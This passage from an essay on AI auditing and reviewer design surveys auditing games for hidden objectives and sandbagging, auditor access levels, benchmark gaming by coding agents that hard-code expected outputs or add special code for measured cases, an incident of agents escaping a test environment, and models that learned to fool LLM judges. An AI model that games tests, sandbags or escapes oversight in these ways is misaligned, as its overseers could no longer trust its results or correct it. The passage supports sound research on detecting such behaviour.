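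The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so we can't tell from its failure which mattered more. It was also only one team, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky than the others. Training data may also be unusually useful in this game. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) say in *AuditBench* that the work of Marks and colleagues inspired their method of teaching a model a behaviour through documents that describe it. An auditor who can search such documents may find something close to a written answer, which is less likely with a fault that arises by accident.

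Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI auditor with chat, data search and tools for examining the model's internals solved the same game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Some of that gain may come from having more attempts. Four independent attempts at 13% each would have about a 43% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.87⁴), although the system would still have to recognise which attempt was right.

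### Auditors who lost

A later game was harder. In Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a team of three or four auditors examined five models and had to decide which were sandbagging, meaning that they concealed their true abilities in tests. The auditors had the models' weights, their test transcripts and a weaker model they knew to be harmless. The rules denied them several other things:

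- They did not know which models were sandbagging, or how the other team had trained them.
- They could not try to work out which existing model each one came from.
- They could not compare scores between the five models.
- In the first phase, they could not train the models to see whether their performance improved.
- They did not learn their first-phase results before starting the second phase.

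In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly suspected all three harmless ones. In the second phase, they had 80 more person-hours and could train the models on a few correct examples. They then classified two of the five correctly.

Taylor and colleagues describe both results as worse than chance. Tossing a coin for each model would average 2.5 correct answers, but would give one or fewer about 19% of the time. With so few models, the game shows that these auditors could not reliably identify sandbagging, but it does not show that their methods were worse than guessing.

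Auditors did better when the models had no training in concealment. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), one person working with an AI auditor correctly classified all five models within two hours. Three of them had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work. The AI auditor's summaries and scores alone exposed only one saboteur. The person found the other two by reading transcripts that the AI auditor had scored as especially concerning.

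### What ignorance is for

In all these games, the organisers withheld information to make the test realistic, since a real auditor doesn't know in advance whether a model has a hidden objective. Anthropic notes that human auditors can't replay a game once they know the answer, which is one reason to test auditing tools with AI auditors that can start afresh each time.

None of these papers claims that ignorance helped the auditors find anything. Taylor and colleagues prohibited some comparisons because they would have helped the auditors. If the auditors had known which original model each of the five test models came from, they could have looked for a drop in scores relative to the original. Comparing the five with one another might have exposed similarities that an auditor testing a single model for a real client would not see.

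The games therefore don't support hiding the grading rules from a reviewer. A reviewer in a working pipeline is there to find faults in the output, so a designer gains nothing by making that job realistically difficult. Withholding information makes sense when the designer is testing the reviewer, for example with planted errors.

### The argument for more access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that outside auditors of AI models usually know too little. They describe four kinds of access:

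| Access | What the auditor can use |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts and the model's outputs |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words |
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights, internal activity and the ability to train it further |
| Outside-the-box | Information about its development, such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results |

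Black-box auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. They can show that a fault exists by triggering it, but harmless replies to the inputs they tried don't rule one out. A developer who knows the tests might also correct the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw. With white-box access, auditors can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to make the model fail. They can also briefly train the model to see whether a dangerous ability that seems to be gone is still there.

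Of the four kinds of access, outside-the-box access is the closest to giving a reviewer the grading rules. Casper and colleagues argue that seeing the developer's test results helps auditors focus on what those tests left out. The objection to withholding a rubric rests on the same reasoning. Their paper surveys many techniques, but it doesn't report an experiment comparing audits done with and without the developer's results.

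*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs. It notes that this access works for any kind of model, carries less risk than stronger access, and shows how the system actually behaves.

### What later studies add

Goyal and colleagues measured how much access helps auditors compared with more data or a larger auditing model. They trained small neural networks as auditors in three tasks. In the second task, a developer answers a query by reporting the model's response to a different input. The table gives AUROC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) for the second and third tasks.

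| Audit task | Effect of more data | Effect of more access |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger auditors | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detecting responses to a different input | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average |
| Detecting lies by a language model | AUROC rises by 0.17 without internal access and 0.06 with it | AUROC rises by 0.13 with the first internal layer and at most 0.01 with each further one |

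The first task concerns only the model's outputs, so seeing inside the model adds little. In the second, the developer falsifies the outputs, so an auditor who sees only the final prediction can do no better than guess. How much access an auditor needs therefore depends on where the evidence of the fault is.

Access was less useful when the fault was unfamiliar. The lie detectors with the most data and full access averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but 0.67 on other kinds. More training data often made them slightly worse on those other kinds, perhaps because they had adapted too closely to the first.

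Sheshadri and colleagues further qualify the case for white-box access. They built 56 models with hidden behaviours and gave an AI auditor, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, different tools for investigating them. With ordinary chat alone, the auditor identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were black-box tools that used another model to generate many varied prompts, which raised the rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. White-box tools, which examine a model's internals, helped with some of the easier models but did worse overall than these.

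These results don't contradict the game that Marks and colleagues ran, because none of the tools let the auditor search the training data. They also depend on how well a fairly small model can use each tool. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could find good evidence that the auditor then ignored or misread.

Outside auditors depend on what developers choose to share. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that auditors often get only black-box access, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that external evaluators have not yet piloted white-box access on closed models. Goyal and colleagues describe a recent case in which OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for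 six days. They had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

Some auditors have seen much more of a developer's reasoning. Anthropic gave the evaluation group METR (2026) an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the company also shared non-public material, and METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. So reading a developer's full argument doesn't always persuade a reviewer, though a single case can't show whether METR would have been more critical without that access.

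### Testers who wrote the defences

Another argument for separating what people know is that someone who helped write a defence is likely to test it against the attacks they already had in mind, which it probably handles. Someone who wrote a rubric may likewise check an answer only for the mistakes the rubric was written to catch. The problem is that these testers haven't thought of other attacks or mistakes, and hiding the document from them would not fix that.

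The NIST control reproduced in graphgrc's *Independent Penetration Testing Agent or Team* separates testers from developers to keep the testing impartial. It requires independent testers to have no conflict of interest over the development, operation or management of the system, but it doesn't require them to be ignorant of how the system works.

No published experiment seems to compare a defence's designers with equally skilled outsiders who have the same information and time. The nearest evidence is that models rated their own faulty patches too highly. This shows leniency towards one's own work, which is a different problem from a lack of new ideas.

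*AuditBench* hints that somebody else's list can help an auditor find one problem but distract it from another. In one setup, the AI auditor could chat with a model and read summaries of conversations based on 106 ready-made scenarios, many of them about opportunities for serious sabotage. It identified one behaviour, deferring to users, in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But it identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60, and its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. The auditor could still chat with the model as before, so the summaries seem to have drawn its attention away from a behaviour it usually found without them.

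This is some evidence that a reviewer with more information can do worse. However, the summaries were not grading rules, and the scenarios behind them were not designed to cover every kind of worrying behaviour. To test the argument about authors, researchers could ask three groups to find faults in the same outputs: the people who wrote the rubric, outsiders who have read it and outsiders who haven't. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of having written the rubric, and comparing the last two would show the effect of knowing it.

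## What happens when the reviewer's verdict reaches the producer

A reviewer who has not read the rubric can notice what the rubric misses, partly because the producer has had no chance to adapt to that reviewer. This changes once the reviewer's verdicts are used to train the producer, choose which outputs to keep, or guide a developer rewriting the prompt. The reviewer's preferences then become a second, unwritten set of grading rules. Selection alone can have this effect. In Gozel's experiment, programs came to share the judge's mistake although nobody trained a model on its verdicts.

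### The medical answer over seven rounds

Suppose a model writes many answers to the ibuprofen question. At first, 60% are sound, and 20% state flatly that taking the tablets four hours apart removes the risk. The other 20% hedge the same false advice, for example by saying that spacing the tablets "should keep the risk low for most people". A rule-blind reviewer accepts 20% of the flat falsehoods and 80% of the hedged ones. It accepts only 70% of the sound answers, because it finds some of them too alarming. In each later round, the model imitates the answers the reviewer just accepted, so its new answers have the same mix as the accepted ones.

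| Round | Answers accepted | Faulty answers that the reviewer catches | Faulty share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 69% | 32% | 32% |
| 3 | 72% | 24% | 32% |
| 5 | 74% | 20% | 36% |
| 7 | 74% | 20% | 43% |

The first verdicts help because they nearly eliminate plainly false answers. But hedged answers pass more often than sound ones, so they keep becoming more common, and by round seven the answers are worse than at the start. Throughout, the reviewer's standards stay the same and its acceptance rate never falls.

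The catch rate would fall with any reviewer who spots some kinds of fault more easily than others, since the easily spotted kinds disappear first. The answers get worse only if the reviewer accepts some kind of faulty answer more often than a sound one. If this reviewer accepted 90% of sound answers, the share of faulty answers would keep shrinking.

### Programs that fit the measured cases

A similar drift can happen when the verdict is a measurement. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 write graphics chip programs for 22 tasks in scientific computing and cryptography. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, the model revised the best program so far. The new version replaced the old one if it gave correct results and scored higher for speed on a few test cases. Nobody asked the models to cheat. After the last round, Gallego measured the winning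 program on a hidden case not used in the search.

The search produced 53 programs that were at least 5% faster than the starting program on the measured cases. On the hidden case, 16 of them (30%) gained less than 5%, ran more slowly or gave wrong results. Two of these failures were harmless because the hidden case already ran about as fast as the chip allowed.

Many of the others contained special code for the measured cases. In one cryptographic task, a setting called d was 2 in every measured case, and Opus wrote a fast path for what it called "the benchmark case". The program ran 8.1 times as fast as the original on those cases but at 90% of the original's speed when d was 3. The task specification forbade programs from fixing such values in advance, and this one complied by looking up d as it ran and then branching on it.

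Another program had no special branch. Opus had reorganised a shared routine, which doubled the speed in the measured mode and cut it to about a third in the hidden mode. The hidden mode never appeared in Opus's reasoning over ten rounds.

Three of the 12 cryptography specifications disclosed a hidden case by mistake, and at least one model wrote code for the disclosed case in each of these three tasks. Four such programs passed the hidden check with large gains, so the 30% figure does not include them.

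Gallego reran the three tasks with and without the disclosure. Without it, the models stopped writing code that depended on the leak, but they passed the hidden check about as often as with it (eight times out of nine, compared with seven). The leak made a clear difference in one case, where the hidden setting required different arithmetic. GPT-5.5's program ran at 2.3 times the original's speed with the disclosure and 0.68 times without it.

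Keeping a test case secret also failed when a model could guess it. One hidden case used a standard length for a cryptographic code, and GPT-5.5 covered it unprompted, though it tuned the other lengths equally well and the gain was real. The checks that stayed informative were those a model could not look up or guess, including a different distribution of input data, a heavier load on the same code, and sizes that are not powers of two, such as 192 and 1,536.

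The 30% figure is rough because Gallego used one type of chip and ran each combination of task and model once. When he repeated three of the Opus runs, one of the gains did not recur.

Gallego also derives a limit on how far a score can mislead after a producer has adapted to it. Suppose the scale has range B, the producer has received k bits of feedback, and the score is an average over N randomly drawn cases. Then, except with probability β, no program's measured score exceeds its true average by more than

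r = B × √( [(k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)] ÷ 2N )

One bit is enough to show which of two programs scored higher. For a ten-round search with β at 5%, keeping r to a tenth of the scale requires about 530 test cases if the producer learns one bit per round. It requires about 67,000 if the producer gets full numerical results for three cases per round, as it did here. The actual search used three test cases. These figures come from a worst-case limit that concerns only whether results on the tested cases hold for new ones. A reviewer with bad judgment could give the same wrong verdicts on both tested and new cases.

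### Hidden tests and LLM judges

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared two checks whose results never reached the producer: held-out tests and an LLM judge. Three coding agents from 2025 (Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI) worked on 154 difficult programming problems. Each agent could read and edit a file of visible tests, so it could easily cheat by copying the expected results into its program. The researchers held back 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem, without telling the agents.

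A program that passes the visible tests but fails a hidden one may have been written to game the tests. The agents produced 14 such programs. On inspection, seven gamed the tests, three took shortcuts that did not solve the general problem, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed every test, including the hidden ones, because the tests covered the possible inputs poorly. Some programs with copied answers failed even the visible tests, so a researcher who checked only the programs that passed those tests would have missed them.

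The LLM judges did better. They saw the problem and the finished program but not the tests, so they largely didn't know the grading rules. On the 145 problems with sound tests, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no known mistakes, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. GPT-5 raised two more false alarms on the other nine problems, whose tests were wrong or rejected some valid answers. It also missed two cases of gaming in that group, both on a problem with an incorrect test. Gabor and colleagues suggest that a judge who can't see the test may think a program written to match it is an honest mistake.

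The judges' record is based on only 12 known cases of gaming. The researchers inspected the programs that at least one check had flagged but only a sample of the rest, so most gaming that every method missed would not be counted as an error. Contest problems are also short, and other researchers have found judges less reliable on larger software projects.

No agent had learned from these judges' verdicts, either, as the model that came to fool Zhou's judge had.

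### Changing the criteria during training

A designer can also try changing the grading criteria during training. *Rubric Dropout* tests this by removing a new random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. Within a step, the judge scores all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria.

GPT-4o-mini supplied the training scores. Every 20 steps, it and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, both scored answers to a separate set of questions. Sonnet's scores played no part in training. In ordinary training on medical questions, the score Sonnet gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave the same answers climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 points to 44.

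The table shows results for the largest model (8 billion parameters) when the researchers dropped about half the criteria. "Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Measure | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge's score, peak | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Stronger judge's score, late | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
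| Gap between the judges, late | 40.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 under the full rubric. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because too few remained to cover what mattered.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. When the researchers grouped similar criteria and dropped each group as a whole, the stronger judge's score rose by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. Nearly all these figures come from a single training run per setting.

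Each selection still comes from the same list, so if no criterion on it covers the timing of doses, no selection will penalise the false sentence about timing.

### Gains that a second school test doesn't show

Education researchers have long checked the results of one test against another. In Texas in the 1990s, students had to pass the state's tests to graduate from high school, and the scores affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the results with those of a national test that carried no rewards or penalties. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group, but by only about 0.13 to 0.15 on the national one. The gap between white and Black students shrank on the state test but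 grew slightly on the national one.

Some of Texas's improvement was real. Its fourth-grade mathematics scores rose much more than the country's on the national test, though they rose even more on the state test.

Klein and colleagues also gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools' average scores on the state mathematics test had almost no correlation (0.02) with their averages on another mathematics test, but the schools were not a representative sample. In *Texas TAAS Scores Revisited*, Lorence used data on all eligible students and found moderate to high correlations between the state tests and another publisher's tests. This weakens the 20-school result but doesn't explain the difference in gains, since two tests can rank students similarly while scores on one rise much faster.

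*Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) describes two ways teaching can inflate scores. Teachers may move time from untested topics to tested ones, or coach students on incidental features of the questions. For example, test writers favour right-angled triangles with whole-number sides, and one preparation book advised students to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A student who memorises these can answer the question without understanding Pythagoras' theorem. When examiners score by rubric, teachers may also teach to the rubric, as one teacher described: "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't."

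Better rules are not a complete remedy. Koretz argues in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (2005) that aligning a test with the curriculum is not enough to prevent score inflation. Phelps, in *The "Teaching to the Test" Family of Fallacies* (2017), denies that high stakes inflate scores by causing teachers to teach to the test. Klein and colleagues considered narrow test preparation a plausible cause of inflation in Texas but did not establish that it was.

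A separate audit test may be infrequent, cover different content or give students little reason to try. Koretz and Béguin therefore propose putting unfamiliar audit questions inside the high-stakes test, such as a triangle problem whose answer is not a whole number. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reports trials of this in New York, where eighth-grade mathematics gains on the state test had been nearly seven times those on the national one. The audit questions behaved as expected in many of the trials but showed no effect in a number of others.

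### When secrecy pays

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) analyzes mathematically when an employer gains by hiding how it will weight performance. The employer wants a worker to divide effort between two tasks, but only the worker knows which one is easier for them. If pay follows a known linear formula, some workers will neglect the harder task, even when the employer offers a choice of formulas.

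In the secret scheme, the employer commits in advance to a random choice between two formulas, each with a 50% chance:

pay = α + β(x₁ + kx₂) or pay = α + β(x₂ + kx₁)

Here x₁ and x₂ are measured performance on the two tasks, and k, between −1 and 1, sets how much the less favoured task counts. Suppose α is 0, β is 1 and k is 0. A worker who puts ten units of effort into one task earns either 10 or nothing, while one who divides the effort equally earns 5 for certain. Both earn 5 on average, but a cautious worker will prefer the certain 5 and do both tasks.

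The employer must pay cautious workers more to accept the uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues prove that a transparent scheme is better if the worker has no private knowledge, if the worker isn't cautious enough, or if the employer doesn't much need both tasks done. A secret scheme can be better if the worker only slightly prefers one task, if the worker is very cautious and the measurements are precise, or if the measurement errors on the two tasks are small or closely related.

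This model depends on the producer being cautious, which limits what it implies for AI. Training usually rewards a higher average score, so it gives an AI no reason to prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 10 or 0. The benefit in *Rubric Dropout* probably has another source. Randomly removing criteria changes only the scale of the average training signal, but it also adds noise. *Rubric Dropout* suggests, as an intuition rather than an established explanation, that this noise slows the learning of tricks that depend on a single criterion.

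### Is a hidden standard fair?

People may reasonably object that they can't meet a standard they don't know or contest a verdict they can't check. This matters most for a teacher or contractor whose income depends on the verdict. A model loses no pay, but its developers and users suffer if the hidden standard is wrong. In Jin and Chen's study, reviewers that weren't given the tests rejected many correct programs.

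Unfair tests may also encourage gaming. In *EvilGenie*, Codex hard-coded expected results on four of the nine problems with faulty or overly strict tests, but on one of the other 145. Claude Code did so on three of the nine and three of the 145, and Gemini on two of the nine and none of the 145. The samples are small, and on some of the nine, a program without hard-coded results had almost no chance of passing.

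But an examiner can hide the questions without hiding the subject. Ederer and colleagues trace the case for secrecy to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates should not know which part of the field an examination would cover, so that they would prepare for all of it. Gallego's hidden cases were fair in this sense, because the specifications required programs to work for settings other than the measured ones. Rejecting the ibuprofen answer for its false sentence is also fair, since anyone who gives medical advice should expect it to be checked for accuracy. Rejecting the charging brief for citing the wrong filing would be unfair, because the request didn't mention filings. The remedy is to add the filing requirement to the request.

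Contesting a verdict requires some disclosure, and the disclosed part of the test can no longer serve as a hidden check. Texas published its test questions after each sitting, so anyone could check them, but the next year's questions were so similar that teachers could prepare students for them. If a producer's developer appeals, a designer could show them the evidence, let a person decide the appeal, and then stop using that case as a hidden check.

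The objection is weaker when no individual result depends on the hidden standard. The national test that Klein and colleagues used gave no scores to individual students or schools, so none of them had a result to contest. Similarly, a designer can use a rule-blind reviewer to judge the rubric or decide when to stop training, and score individual outputs only by the disclosed rules.

### How often, how much and how long

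The stronger judge in *Rubric Dropout* scored the model 30 times over 600 steps, often enough to show roughly when the model's answers began to get worse. A single check at the end would not have shown when the decline began. If a developer then keeps the version with the best score, the reviewer's verdicts have become a mild form of selection, since choosing among 30 versions conveys less than five bits of information. By Gallego's formula, with 1,000 questions and β at 5%, that choice raises the allowance for error from about 4 points out of 100 to about 6. Sending the producer a separate accept-or-reject verdict on each of the 1,000 questions would raise it to about 59.

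The producer should therefore receive as little of the verdict as the job allows, such as one result for a whole batch. The reviewer's reasons can go to the rubric's maintainer. If the reviewer objects to the advice about timing, the maintainer can add a criterion against it so that the grader can catch the error in later answers. Some of the reviewer's tastes will still reach the producer, but the maintainer can leave out objections that are only matters of taste.

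New questions help when the producer has adapted to the old ones, but not when it has adapted to the reviewer, because a model that has learned to hedge false advice will do so on any question. Testing the reviewer with planted faults of the old kind may not reveal the problem either. In round seven of the medical example, the reviewer would still catch 80% of planted false statements made without hedging, but only 20% of the faulty answers the model wrote itself.

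A better test is to have experts check samples of recently accepted answers, and to replace the reviewer or stop using its verdicts as feedback if the share of faulty answers rises. In the example, that share starts to rise in round three, four rounds before the model's answers become worse than at the start. The first rise is only about two percentage points, and detecting it would take thousands of checked answers. By round five the rise is about eight points, which several hundred checked answers per round would usually be enough to detect.

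A producer that has learned to fool one reviewer may also fool a different model. The producer that learned to fool Zhou's judge also got many wrong answers past a panel of judges from other model families. Before relying on a replacement reviewer, the designer should test it on wrong answers that the old reviewer accepted.

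## Combining reviewers who know different things

A designer can have two reviewers check the same output in separate sessions, one with the grading rules and one without, and then compare their verdicts. The three-step protocol described earlier gets both judgments from one reviewer, who may drop a sound objection after reading the rules. With two reviewers, the one without the rules never has to reconsider an objection because of them.

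### What a disagreement suggests

A rule-aware reviewer who only checks the criteria will pass the ibuprofen answer with the perfect score, while a rule-blind reviewer who knows enough medicine will fail it. Their disagreement suggests that the rules have a gap, but a difference in taste can also cause such a disagreement. A rule-blind reviewer who prefers short answers may reject an accurate one for its length, or may hold a program to a made-up requirement, as some of Jin and Chen's code reviewers did.

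The reviewers disagree in the opposite direction on the charging brief that cites a press release. The rule-blind reviewer passes it because it reads well and covers the seven topics, while the rule-aware reviewer fails it because the rubric requires a particular filing. When reviewers split this way, the output probably lacks something the rubric requires. The designer should still check that somebody needs it, because some model-written rubrics give credit for things no user asked for.

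| Rule-aware | Rule-blind | Likely explanations | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | Gap in the rules, or a matter of taste | Is the fault real, and would the user mind? |
| Fail | Pass | Missed requirement, or a needless criterion | Is the item missing, and does anyone need it? |
| Fail | Fail | Real fault, or a harmless feature that both dislike | Do the reviewers object to the same thing? |
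| Pass | Pass | Sound output, or a fault that both missed | Nothing points to a fault, so check a sample |

Even when both reviewers fail an output, their reasons are worth comparing. If the rule-aware reviewer objects to a missing kidney warning and the rule-blind reviewer objects to the advice about timing, each has found a fault that the other missed.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are gamed. The rule-aware reviewer flags 30% of the gamed outputs and 5% of the 900 sound ones, which gives 30 catches and 45 false alarms. Its precision is 40%, since 30 of its 75 flags are correct. The rule-blind reviewer flags 60% of the gamed outputs and 15% of the sound ones, which gives 60 catches, 135 false alarms and a precision of 31%.

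The pair's performance depends on how often both reviewers catch the same outputs. If their errors are independent, the chance that both flag a gamed output is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%. If the rule-blind reviewer catches everything the rule-aware one does, that chance reaches its maximum of 30%. The table shows both cases, with false alarms assumed to be independent in each.

| Flagged by | Catches if independent | Catches if contained | False alarms | Precision if independent | Precision if contained |
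|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either reviewer | 72 | 60 | 173 | 29% | 26% |
| Both reviewers | 18 | 30 | 7 | 73% | 82% |
| Only the rule-blind reviewer | 42 | 30 | 128 | 25% | 19% |
| Only the rule-aware reviewer | 12 | 0 | 38 | 24% | 0% |

In the contained case, adding the rule-aware reviewer to the rule-blind one produces 38 more false alarms and no more catches. With these catch rates, a correlation of only 0.53 between the two reviewers' flags on gamed outputs means complete containment.

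Shared false alarms also matter. If the rule-blind reviewer's 135 false alarms included all 45 of the rule-aware reviewer's, the precision of "both flag" in the contained case would drop from 82% to 40%, no better than the rule-aware reviewer alone.

The overlap could also be smaller than expected by chance, because the rule-aware reviewer should be better at spotting criteria wrongly marked as met, and the rule-blind reviewer should be better at spotting faults that no criterion covers. If they never caught the same output, together they would catch 90 of the 100. No published experiment seems to have measured this overlap.

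To find gaps in the rules, a designer would look at the outputs that only the rule-blind reviewer flags, but about three quarters of them are sound even in the independent case. That share is much higher when gaming is rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 outputs were gamed, about 4 of the 145 in this group would be, or 3%.

The overlap also affects how many missed faults a designer thinks are left. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking one catch and counting the marked animals in the next. Applied to faults that an expert has confirmed, the same method gives

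estimated total = rule-aware catches × rule-blind catches ÷ catches in common

With independent errors, the estimate is 30 × 60 ÷ 18 = 100, which is correct. In the contained case, it is 30 × 60 ÷ 30 = 60. The designer, who already has 60 confirmed faults, would conclude that none remain, although both reviewers missed another 40.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers have relied on independent errors before. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

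Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on some inputs as many as eight programs failed together, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently, at the 99% confidence level.

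Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that an average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million. If failures were independent, a majority vote among three versions with that failure rate would fail on about 1.5 in a million. The actual figure was about 40. Voting removed more than nine tenths of the failures, but it left more than 20 times as many as independence would predict. A later NASA experiment with 20 less reliable programs also rejected independence, but the excess was much smaller. A majority vote among three versions failed on about 200 inputs in a million, against roughly 110 expected.

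Supporters of N-version programming blamed the result on students having developed the programs casually. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, when the critics had published failure rates.

Their explanation is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. When they asked the programmers which parts had given the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. They also found that versions with seemingly unrelated mistakes, sometimes in quite different parts of the program, failed on the same inputs. Two reviewers might likewise pass the same bad answer for different reasons, one because no criterion covers the false claim and the other because it doesn't know enough pharmacology.

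All 27 programmers had the same specification, though, whereas the two reviewers have different information, which may make their errors less alike. But the programmers were 27 different people, and a designer may well use two copies of one model as the reviewers, which could make their errors more alike. The question has become practical again for programs too, because people now use language models to write many versions cheaply, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes.

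### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Using models from different companies may not make reviewers fully independent, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected if they had guessed at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

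Models shared more mistakes when they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for those similarities. A designer who picks the best model from each of two companies may therefore get less variety than they might expect.

Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to judge the others. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer.

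These figures can't be used directly in the worked example, because they measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer once both have failed, not how often both fail on the same question. Some of the "mistakes" that accurate models share may also be errors in the answer key. The study also gave every model the same question and nothing else, so it doesn't measure how much variety different information would add.

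### Two readings of one document

*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) shows how easily a shared source of information can make a check meaningless. One agent, the specifier, turned a clinical trial's eligibility criteria, such as a minimum age and a maximum body mass index, into a formal rule. Another, the implementer, wrote a program to decide whether a patient qualifies. The proof checker Dafny then tested whether the program always gives the same result as the rule.

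When both agents started from the same list of facts extracted from the document, the check succeeded on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the shared list left the agents almost nothing to disagree about. If the list had contained the wrong age limit, both would have used it.

Maji then had each agent read the original text for itself. The implementer knew which variables the specifier had used but not the limits it had set. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, the two agreed on only 59.3% of the documents that could be compared. The rest split into two kinds of disagreement, which resemble the kinds that arise between reviewers:

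- In 26.4% of documents, the agents set incompatible limits for the same variable.
- In 14.3%, their limits were compatible where they overlapped, but one agent had captured something the other had missed.

Agreement fell as documents became more complicated, from 78.6% for those with up to three conditions to 15.4% for those with eight or more. Pairing different models did not help. The newest pair agreed on 34.4% of documents, and a pair of GPT-4.1-mini and the weaker GPT-4.1-nano agreed on 53.0% or 14.3%, depending on which model had which role.

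The agents' instructions probably caused some of this. The specifier had to read the text literally, while the implementer had to work out what the trial's designers intended. That is a reasonable way to get two different readings, but it means the 40.7% disagreement between two copies of one model isn't simply random error. Maji also had no correct answers to compare with, so a disagreement shows that at least one agent was wrong, but not which one.

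In one case, an implementer that found no numerical limits in the text wrote a program that called the specifier's rule. The proof checker accepted the program because it was comparing the rule with itself. Maji caught this by searching the programs for the rule's name. A reviewer who can see a colleague's verdict can similarly copy it, and that would be harder to spot.

### Separate assurance for software

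Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, propose separating the AI agent that builds software from the verifier that checks it. The verifier works in a new session and first writes tests from the specification, without seeing the code. After the system freezes those tests, the verifier reads the code and adds more. The builder learns only which inputs made its program fail and never sees the tests. A person approves in advance what the verifier must demonstrate and decides at the end whether to release the program.

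They tested the two rounds of checking on three small services, such as a room-booking system, with 46 planted faults and five runs per service. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the builder, wrote correct programs every time, so the results concern only the planted faults. The builder's own tests caught 85% of them, while tests by a copy of the same model in a new session caught 95%. The new session's tests did better on 11 faults, the builder's did better on one, and the two tied on the other 34 (p = 0.006).

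GPT-5.5 in the verifier's role caught only 85%. Sion and April note that the model may be weaker at this task, so the result doesn't prove that a different company's model adds nothing. But the result is consistent with Song's finding that a mixed pair of reviewers did not clearly beat two reviews by the better model.

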